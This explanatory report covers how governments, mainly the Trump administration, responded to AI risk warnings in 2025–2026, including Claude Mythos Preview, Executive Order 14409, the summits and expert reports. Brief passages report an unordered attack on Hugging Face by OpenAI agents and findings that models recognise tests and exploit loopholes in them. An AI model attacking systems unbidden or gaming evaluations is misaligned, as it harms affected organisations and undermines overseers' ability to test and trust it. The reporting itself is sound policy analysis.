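Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. His subject was AI opportunity, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He said he was not there to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of ...", referring to the Bletchley summit. He said "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". It would be won by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that excessive regulation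 might kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and suggested that companies asking for rules might want to crush their future competitors.

Vance was unusually open about discounting the warnings. British ministers who wanted to play down a risk had tended to say that they took it seriously but did not want to be alarmist, whereas Vance told heads of government that they were giving the subject too much attention. His reasons were about the downsides of regulation and who would gain from it, so they would have applied just as well if every expert finding about the models had been correct.

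Other officials expressed similar views over the following year. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute, he said people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". In 2026 the administration declined to back the second *International AI Safety Report*.

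### David Sacks and Anthropic

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic became public in October 2025. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Axios' *New AI battle*, he argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity, and that they had to accept that it could before anyone could work out how to "tame it and live together".

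David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a firm shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was harming start-ups.

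A real dispute about legislation lay behind this. The White House had supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, arguing that fifty different sets of rules would slow innovation. Anthropic called the ban "too blunt", and after it failed in Congress, the company backed SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading AI developers. No other major developer did so, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Sacks therefore had some evidence that Anthropic wanted state regulation, but much less evidence that it expected to profit from it.

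Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 21 October with a long statement about what he called inaccurate claims. He defended the company's policy record and tried to distinguish Vance's position from Sacks's. He said he strongly agreed with the vice president's recent view that the country should maximise AI's helpful uses, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimise harmful ones. Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex".

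By this stage the argument was mostly about who was on which side. Clark had made a claim about the technology, and Sacks had answered with a claim about Clark's employer. Sacks's claim could be true without making Clark's false. Axios pointed out that the White House team had its own ties to Silicon Valley money, and that Anthropic was raising and spending billions to build the technology it said people should fear.

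### The change of tone after Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, some decades old. It decided against a general release and gave access to a limited group of companies so that they could repair their systems before others had equally capable models.

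That day Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the country's largest banks to the Treasury to make sure the banks were ready. Fox News' *Bessent, Powell summon Wall Street CEOs for emergency meeting* named the chief executives of Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Wells Fargo among those present. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, traced part of Bessent's concern to banks' own worries about an attack that would stop them from sending money.

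Fourteen months after Vance mocked hand-wringing about AI safety, Fed Chair Jerome Powell and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent endorsed a specific warning when they met top bank CEOs. It is not clear that either had results from an official test. A Treasury spokesman told CBS News that the White House was leading a taskforce across several agencies and that Trump was approaching AI security "in a thoughtful manner", but he cited no test result (*Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*). Anthropic had briefed senior officials about its Mythos model, according to a source close to the company. The Federal Reserve had no access to Mythos for at least three months after the meeting, according to a CNBC story reposted by ChinaTechNews, *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). It therefore probably relied on the company's account or on what other agencies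 told it.

This is awkward for the administration, whose AI adviser, Sacks, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering six months earlier. If he was right, the Fed should have been suspicious. Bessent and Powell's decision was still reasonable, because asking banks to repair their software does little harm if the warning turns out to be exaggerated.

The government did get direct evidence of its own. By early May the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. That work would soon have shown the agency whether the model could find real flaws. The Commerce Department's testing centre was also evaluating models, and in May Google,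 Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to theirs. In June, however, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, which left outsiders with no good way to compare the government's findings with Anthropic's claims.

Officials also started to restrict the model. When Anthropic proposed widening access from about 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds and said it feared the company lacked the computing power to serve both those companies and government customers. Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power. The administration meanwhile discussed a formal review of new models before release, similar to what Biden had ordered and Trump had revoked.

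At the same time, the Pentagon was trying to drop Anthropic as a supplier. The company had refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and in February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had labelled it a supply-chain risk, which barred federal contractors from using its products. Some officials were therefore phasing out Anthropic's models on national security grounds while others were helping agencies get Mythos for the same reason. By 21 June Trump had changed his mind and said that the company had "behaved very responsibly", according to PYMNTS's *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat* (2026).

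### Executive Order 14409

Trump turned the new concern into policy on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. In May he had abandoned a draft that would have given the government 90 days with a new model before release. The version he signed allows 30, Tom's Hardware reported. The order puts innovation first in both its title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, and its opening section, where Trump says that America leads the world partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

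Most of the order is about defence against cyberattacks. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening protection of military and civilian government networks, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would share newly discovered software flaws and agree which to repair first. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

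The part that concerns AI developers works in three steps:

- Agencies build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations and decide what level of ability makes something a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the decision about each model.
- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
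- The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for developers, and Trump added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". That clause rules out the Gladstone report's central proposal. The order also has nothing about biological weapons or systems escaping their developers' control, although the report treated loss of control as one of two main dangers.

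The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, said the scheme could fail if important developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. Trump provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for any to run the clearinghouse the following year. If agencies collected sensitive details about the most capable models in one place, they would also give spies and criminals a good target.

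A fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, made a different criticism in a proposal published with *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which is that the NSA both helps to write the test and decides who has passed it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. Those mistakes might delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Developers also cannot see what the government is testing for or check that it treats them all alike, which gives them less reason to volunteer. The proposal would hand the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose income does not depend on AI companies. This would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year, at least three times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

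On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to The Next Web. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so they knew more than the public about how the government proposed to assess them. There is a decent argument for keeping a cyber test secret, because publishing it would tell attackers what the government can detect and let developers train their models to score well, but the government could withhold the test without withholding everything else.

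The administration was also willing to use compulsion. By early July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The ban was temporary, but it was a stronger intervention than any the British government had made against a developer. It followed no published standard, and other companies could not have told from the order what would prompt a similar ban.

### "Hoax"

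On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. He pointed to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators verify their safety practices, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments, including authoritarian ones, cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed unilaterally to letting in outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

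While in Ireland that weekend, Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to LBC's *Trump downplays AI risks as ‘things that won’t happen’*. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

On 14 September Trump went much further, calling the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX" in a series of posts. He described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that he compared people calling for guardrails with those who had warned about climate change, which he also considers a hoax.

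Later that day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. Over speakerphone, Trump assured the audience of investors and technology executives that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had put AI safety on the same list as the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Sacks and his fellow podcasters had already suggested the week before that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

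Events can test Trump's forecast that something "won't happen", although he gave neither a date nor a reason for it. Calling the danger a "hoax" is much harder to defend, because it accuses Amodei and the others of not believing their own warnings. It is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the danger had led Trump's own Treasury secretary to call in the banks.

Trump's one argument about motives was to ask when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but it contradicts Sacks's earlier claim that Anthropic wanted regulation because the company would benefit from it. If Trump was right that the rules would ruin the companies, their request for them looks more sincere.

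The president was also arguing with company executives instead of his own experts. The American testing centre was under orders not to publish, so the best-known warnings in Washington came from people who sold AI. A politician could dismiss those warnings as self-interested much more easily than warnings from government experts. In London, the warning that November came from civil servants, in a letter that the prime minister published.

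### The accord and the task force

On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. The external auditor resembles Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, which Trump had seemed to reject earlier that month. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

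On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. An intelligence chief is a plausible choice for someone who sees AI mainly as a contest with China and a source of cyberattacks, but a less obvious one for judging whether a company can control its own product.

By mid-November the task force was working on the incidents that Trump's critics had been citing. Its members met to find ways to persuade organisations in critical sectors such as banking, energy and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief and the task force's vice chair, described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. Companies had often disclosed such incidents weeks or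 months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The administration announced no duty to report and relied on encouraging companies to disclose incidents.

Trump's own language softened over the same weeks. After Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections, he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he didn't "mind guardrails" and was ready to work with Democrats on them, Financial Express reported. He thought the risks were manageable and still opposed any rule that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. On 19 November, after his visit to China, he told NBC that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least at a minimal level. When asked what a minimal level was, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, citing Reuters.

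Trump had moved from claiming that AI needed no guardrail other than himself to agreeing with Xi that it needed some. That doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind about the larger risks. He never withdrew the word "hoax", and someone can favour minimal guardrails against hackers while believing that AI will never take over anything. He had also already expressed some caution in September, when he told the Los Angeles audience that "we have to be careful", though not to the point of stopping an industry.

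### The race with China

Trump gave several reasons for resisting limits on AI. He trusted his own judgement, thought data centres would make the country rich (he called them "the oil of the next 20, 25 years"), and suspected the motives of people who warned about AI. He cited China most often. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he told CBS, and he claimed that China had no guardrails.

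The claim about China is wrong as he put it, because Beijing has regulated public generative AI services since 2023, although largely to control their output. His wider argument deserves more attention. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States loses its lead, and people over whom Washington has no influence may build the dangerous systems anyway. Amodei evidently saw this difficulty, since his plan ultimately depended on cooperation with authoritarian governments.

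Still, this argument is about the downsides of restraint and has no bearing on whether the danger exists. It is also weaker if the danger is loss of control, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked specifically for the government's help with international coordination. Trump's conversation with Xi suggests some coordination was possible, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's September claim that only China would welcome limits on AI.

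His advisers did not apply the argument consistently either. Sacks cited the race with China as a reason to avoid regulation, but also pressed for looser controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. Amodei, whom Sacks accused of putting American innovation at risk, wanted those controls tightened. The sales may, as their supporters say, keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but someone who mainly feared that China would catch up would normally be cautious about selling it the chips.

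The administration acted fairly quickly on AI-assisted hacking, where the NSA could watch a model find flaws and a bank could estimate the cost of an outage. It mostly rejected warnings about loss of control, which depend on an argument about future systems. The July attack by OpenAI's agents involved both dangers, since it was a real cyberattack that nobody had ordered. The task force responded by asking how companies should report such attacks. Amodei had been most worried about a different question, whether developers can prevent them.

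### Congress

Until 2026, the main fight over AI in Congress was about whether states could regulate it at all. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in 2025, but the White House kept trying to limit state regulation. In the spring of 2026, its officials were pressing legislators from the president's own party in Nebraska and Tennessee, two states that usually vote Republican, to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency.

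Members of Congress proposed a good deal of AI legislation but passed little of it. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would set up security testing and transparency rules for frontier systems. After the summer's incidents, members of both parties backed legislation that raised the possibility of the government shutting down a dangerous system, which is close to the emergency powers Gladstone had proposed two years earlier.

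On 19 November a group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 founders were Republicans, which is notable given the White House's opposition to regulation (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The chairs are Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. They plan to have developers, independent experts and officials brief members, and to push for bipartisan laws on AI safety and incident response.

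The caucus's founders listed catastrophic misuse, threats to national security and "loss of control over advanced systems" among the possible consequences of faster progress. Trump's executive order had left out loss of control. The founders also promised "targeted" measures that would not endanger innovation, and avoided the kind of licensing scheme that had made the Gladstone report so easy to set aside. The caucus is an informal group that cannot pass legislation, and its 26 members make up about 6 per cent of the House. Its importance will depend on whether the Democrats who take over the committees in January use its work, and on how many more Republicans are willing to disagree with the president about AI.

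Congress had until early December to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats. It had temporarily extended the law in September. Trump's task force was relying on companies to report AI-powered attacks voluntarily, and they would have less reason to do so if those protections lapsed.

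## How have other governments and international bodies responded?

British and American politicians were mostly responding to different documents, so it is hard to tell how much their responses reflected politics and how much the evidence in front of them. The *International AI Safety Report* allows a fairer comparison because dozens of governments received the same text. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in early February 2026, about two weeks before an AI summit in New Delhi.

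### What the report found

The second edition is narrower than the first, which Peter Kyle had cited to Parliament, and draws on more evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, though the experts could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

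The experts were more reassuring about loss of control, by which they mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers might miss a dangerous capability before release. This weakens the reassurance, which depends partly on the same kind of testing. The chair said in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

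The experts presented four scenarios for 2030, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and ranging from stagnation to acceleration, but did not predict how fast AI would improve. Ministers can therefore cite the report whether they expect progress to stall or accelerate. The experts also used only evidence published before December 2025, so the report does not cover Claude Mythos Preview or the attack on Hugging Face.

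### Who supported it

Nominating an expert to the report's advisory panel is different from supporting the project or accepting the experts' findings. Twenty-nine countries nominated someone for the second edition, as did the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The official announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes the report as "backed by" this panel. Readers can easily shorten that to "backed by 30 countries", which is a much bigger claim. China nominated an expert, for instance, but we can't infer from that whether Beijing thinks an AI system could escape control.

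Britain commissioned the report and helped to run its secretariat, but Kanishka Narayan's foreword for Britain praised it only in general terms. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, came closer to accepting its findings. He wrote in his foreword that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "are still immature", that there were significant gaps in the evidence, and that governments had to close these gaps alongside innovation.

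The United States is not on the list of nominating countries. Its Commerce Department was named on the first edition, which experts prepared almost entirely while Joe Biden was president. American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to put their government's name to the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. When a reporter asked the Commerce Department why, it did not explain.

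Officials may have disliked something in the text, or they may have been avoiding international agreements, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before. They did not publicly dispute any of the findings. The practical loss was small, because researchers at American universities still helped write the report and the leading AI companies still reviewed it. But American officials could now ignore the findings without having to explain why their own government had supported them.

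### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley in 2023, governments signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. By the Paris meeting in February 2025, the AI Safety Summit had become the AI Action Summit, and the hosts focused on investment. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement, which dealt with the ethics of AI. Vice President Vance had made the American objection clear in his speech against excessive regulation. Britain cited concerns about national security and global governance, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the same week.

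The next meeting, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, was open to the public and drew 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), whose writers attended, called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". India's embassy in Belgrade published the closing text as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). It covers access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. It never uses the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", but uses "voluntary" ten times. The signatories came closest to a warning when they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

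India hosted the summit, and Vaishnaw had just written in his foreword that dangerous-capability thresholds were a practical way to reduce high-impact failures. The declaration mentioned neither. He had told reporters that he wanted as many countries as possible to endorse it, according to Common Dreams (2026). A text that mentions no dangers is easier for everyone to sign. The embassy's list has 89 names, including China, Russia, Iran, Britain and the European Union. AI companies endorsed a separate pair of commitments, also voluntary, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

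The United States signed too, although Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back adoption, and that a focus on "speculative risks" would protect established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also feared that governments would use safety as an excuse for tyranny, and that countries would abandon AI as they had abandoned nuclear power for decades, despite the abundance it could provide.

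The nuclear comparison is a fair warning about the harm too much caution can do, but it assumes that caution about AI is excessive, and the experts and the White House disagree about that. Kratsios was also promoting American AI. In the same speech he announced new financing to help developing countries buy it, and it is difficult to persuade customers to adopt a technology quickly while discussing how it might escape control. He did accept that some regulation was necessary to earn the public's trust, as long as each country wrote its own.

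Within three weeks, the United States declined to support a report that contained findings but no obligations, and signed a declaration that contained neither. Because neither document imposed obligations, a fear of being bound by international rules cannot explain the difference. The United States may have objected to the findings, or it may have wanted to please India, which joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, at the same summit.

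### The G7

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies went through a similar change, but they had started out as enthusiasts. According to Kraus, their statements from 2016 to 2018 mostly concerned growth and innovation, with some attention to privacy and bias. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made them more cautious. In 2023 they set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct advising developers to test their models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves.

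Two years later, in Canada, G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that did not contain the word "safety". Their main worries were the strain on power grids and the danger that some people would miss out on the technology. The code of conduct was still in force, but American officials had turned against such documents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized vague "codes of conduct" that promoted alien cultural agendas. This was an odd target because, according to a Biden adviser whom Kraus quotes, the G7 code drew heavily on promises that American companies had made to the Biden White House.

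AI safety returned to the agenda when G7 leaders met at Évian, France, in June 2026, but mostly as child protection. They agreed on measures against AI-generated abuse material and on chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). They also discussed sharing information about AI incidents. Their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, even though officials had updated its reporting framework the month before. For the first time, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies joined the leaders for a working lunch.

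Kraus thinks President Trump's return to office was a major cause of this change, partly because leaders who wanted to avoid a quarrel with him had reason to avoid the subject. But Kraus shows that the change began earlier. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although France had proposed eighteen months earlier that the act should cover such models. In between, French investors and politicians had gained a national champion in the start-up Mistral, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that compliance costs "could kill" it.

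In neither explanation did anyone find that the risks were smaller than they had thought. Bengio and colleagues found more evidence of several dangers in the same years that leaders stopped mentioning them. The leaders may still have been right to give more weight to the benefits, since AI had become far more useful and almost a billion people were using it. But that is a reason to discuss both the benefits and the risks, as the G7 did in 2024.

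### The UN panel's first report

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the New Delhi summit that AI policy could not be built on guesswork, and presented the UN's new scientific panel as the remedy. The panel has 40 members from every region of the world. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, and Yoshua Bengio.

The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at the opening session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which all 193 member states could attend. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the panel found that the length of software task AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. About 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest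 AI supercomputers was in the United States, it found, and 15 per cent was in China. The panel warned that by the time policymakers have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act on it, but the co-chairs made no recommendations, because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The panel's conclusions are close to those of the *International AI Safety Report*, and people at a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised took this as a sign of growing agreement about AI risks. The similarity is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, and both draw on much of the same research. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel's report did not establish its independence.

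Guterres responded to the report by calling for a global system to govern AI. The European Commission's representative, Roberto Viola, stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a working-level White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked instead about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. The administration thereby avoided having to attack the panel's findings, and no senior American official did so in Geneva.

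On 1 June, a month before the panel reported, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* adds that he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though the White House had not yet decided how to do so. His examples were all harms that people cause by misusing AI, and did not include loss of control.

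Helberg objected to international bodies that the United States does not lead. Later that month, at a Pax Silica summit in Washington, his department persuaded 34 other countries to sign a joint statement in favour of AI and growth.

Before the Geneva meeting, UN officials collected more than 1,500 written submissions about what it should cover. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the computers, skills and money to use AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. The lack of computing power in some countries, shown in the panel's figures, explains this difference better than complacency does. A government with almost no computing power is already being left out, and it could do little to prevent a future loss of control over a system in California.

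### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", which is close to what the experts mean by frontier risk. Most other governments left these risks to the companies' own frameworks.

The EU has also been retreating from AI regulation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. In 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the act's obligations for "high-risk" systems by 16 months. American officials had been pushing it to go further. Helberg warned in Brussels in April that regulation was driving American companies away, and that Europe was falling behind in a way that would take years to reverse.

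The postponement covers rules for "high-risk" AI, which in the act refers mainly to sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending, rather than to how capable a model is, so it was not a response to warnings about frontier AI. The EU delayed its protections against unfair or faulty decisions, a better-documented risk, and left its separate rules for the most capable models in place. It is unclear whether it will enforce those rules against American companies. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and a few weeks later Viola warned in Geneva about the race to the bottom.

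### China

China nominated an expert for the *International AI Safety Report* and signed the declarations at both Bletchley and New Delhi. It also seems to have used the report at home. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and guide the officials who track such problems. The participants spoke anonymously and gave no examples, so this needs confirming. If they are right, Chinese officials have used the report's framework more than the White House has, which weakens the American argument that safety is a luxury in a race with China.

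Some thought Chinese leaders would take catastrophic risks seriously only once there was evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others believed that recent American models had already begun to change minds. Chinese AI companies talk about superintelligence in much the same way as American ones, but the government is more interested in getting businesses to use AI.

China presents itself as the partner of countries that feel excluded. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. No Western country and few African ones took part, and some participants dismissed it as being for show, without clear commitments. When Trump called the danger from AI a hoax that September, China and Europe were both calling for guardrails, according to Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026).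 However, "guardrails" can cover quite different rules.

### Australia

Australia's Senate set up a committee on AI in March 2024. That November, the committee called for a new economy-wide law to regulate high-risk uses of AI, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The Australian Government (2026) replied more than sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026. It preferred to build on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination. It also described its new AI Safety Institute, which will test frontier models and advise ministers but will not be a regulator. The institute has A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, which is less than a tenth of its British counterpart's annual budget.

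Hunter Jay, a software engineer who runs an AI safety centre in Sydney, complained to the government in a letter titled *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*. He argued that ministers had ignored the two most important dangers, the misuse of highly capable models and the loss of control over them. He thought that models might be able to evade human oversight within two to five years.

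He is right about loss of control. The government's response never mentioned it, and did not discuss how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. He is only partly right about misuse, which the government addressed briefly in a long document about adoption. It wrote that AI would "almost certainly amplify and reshape existing national security risks", and that its Home Affairs department was coordinating a group on synthetic biology and AI. It also mentioned AI-enabled crime, better protection for critical infrastructure and a plan for handling AI-related crises, but did not describe what an engineered disease or a serious cyberattack might do.

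The government could fairly reply that it was answering the senators' question, which was about adopting AI. Jay anticipated this reply and wrote that a government responding to a report on adopting nuclear energy would be expected to discuss physical safety.

The Australian government cited the *International AI Safety Report* only to show that Australia takes part in international research. It was proud of "our contributions" to the report but mentioned none of its findings, although the second edition had come out two months earlier with a section on loss of control. Australia had nominated an expert and supported the project, but the government did not say whether it accepted the report's conclusions.

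Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) announced in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that the government had backed an opposition proposal for another inquiry into AI, this time by a joint committee of both houses of Parliament. The government backed the proposal in August, less than five months after responding to the previous inquiry.

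## How are warnings about jobs and the economy received?

Governments often respond to economic warnings about AI by arguing about the figures, even when they respond to warnings of catastrophe by questioning people's motives. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax. Eight months earlier, his own Council of Economic Advisers had written much more carefully about jobs. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) described the evidence as mixed and cited studies on both sides.

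One reason is that anyone can check an economic warning. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly unemployment rate, but no agency publishes a monthly measure of how close AI systems are to escaping control. Economic warnings also concern voters, who know whether they have found a job. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Steve Bannon, a senior official in Trump's first term, predicted that AI job losses would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

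Finance ministries and central banks also employ forecasters, so a minister who doubts an AI company's prediction about unemployment can ask them for a second opinion. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned in October 2026 that AI could shift income from workers to the owners of capital, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). That gives treasuries a reason to worry, because such a shift would leave governments that rely heavily on wage taxes with less to spend, possibly just as more people needed help.

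Monthly figures describe only what has already happened. Dario Amodei of Anthropic feared that business leaders would see the savings from replacing people with AI and act on them almost overnight. If he is right, the statistics could look reassuring until shortly before they became terrible. A good month is therefore strong evidence against a forecast of job losses this year, but only weak evidence against one for 2030.

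### What it means for a job to be exposed

People who argue about AI and work often confuse exposure, automation and unemployment. A job is exposed to AI if AI could do, or help with, an important part of its tasks. It is likely to be automated if employers would find AI alone good enough at those tasks and cheaper than a person. A worker is unemployed only if she has no job and is looking for one. A worker in a highly exposed job can get a pay rise because she now produces more, and someone whose job disappears may find another within weeks.

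President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers carefully distinguished exposure to AI from harm in *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Council used a government database that rates how important 41 kinds of activity are to each occupation. It judged that AI could feasibly be used in 16 of them, and scored each occupation by how much more important those 16 were than the rest. It labelled the top quarter of occupations highly exposed, and these contained 20 per cent of American employment. The scores have no natural break, so a different cutoff would have given a different percentage.

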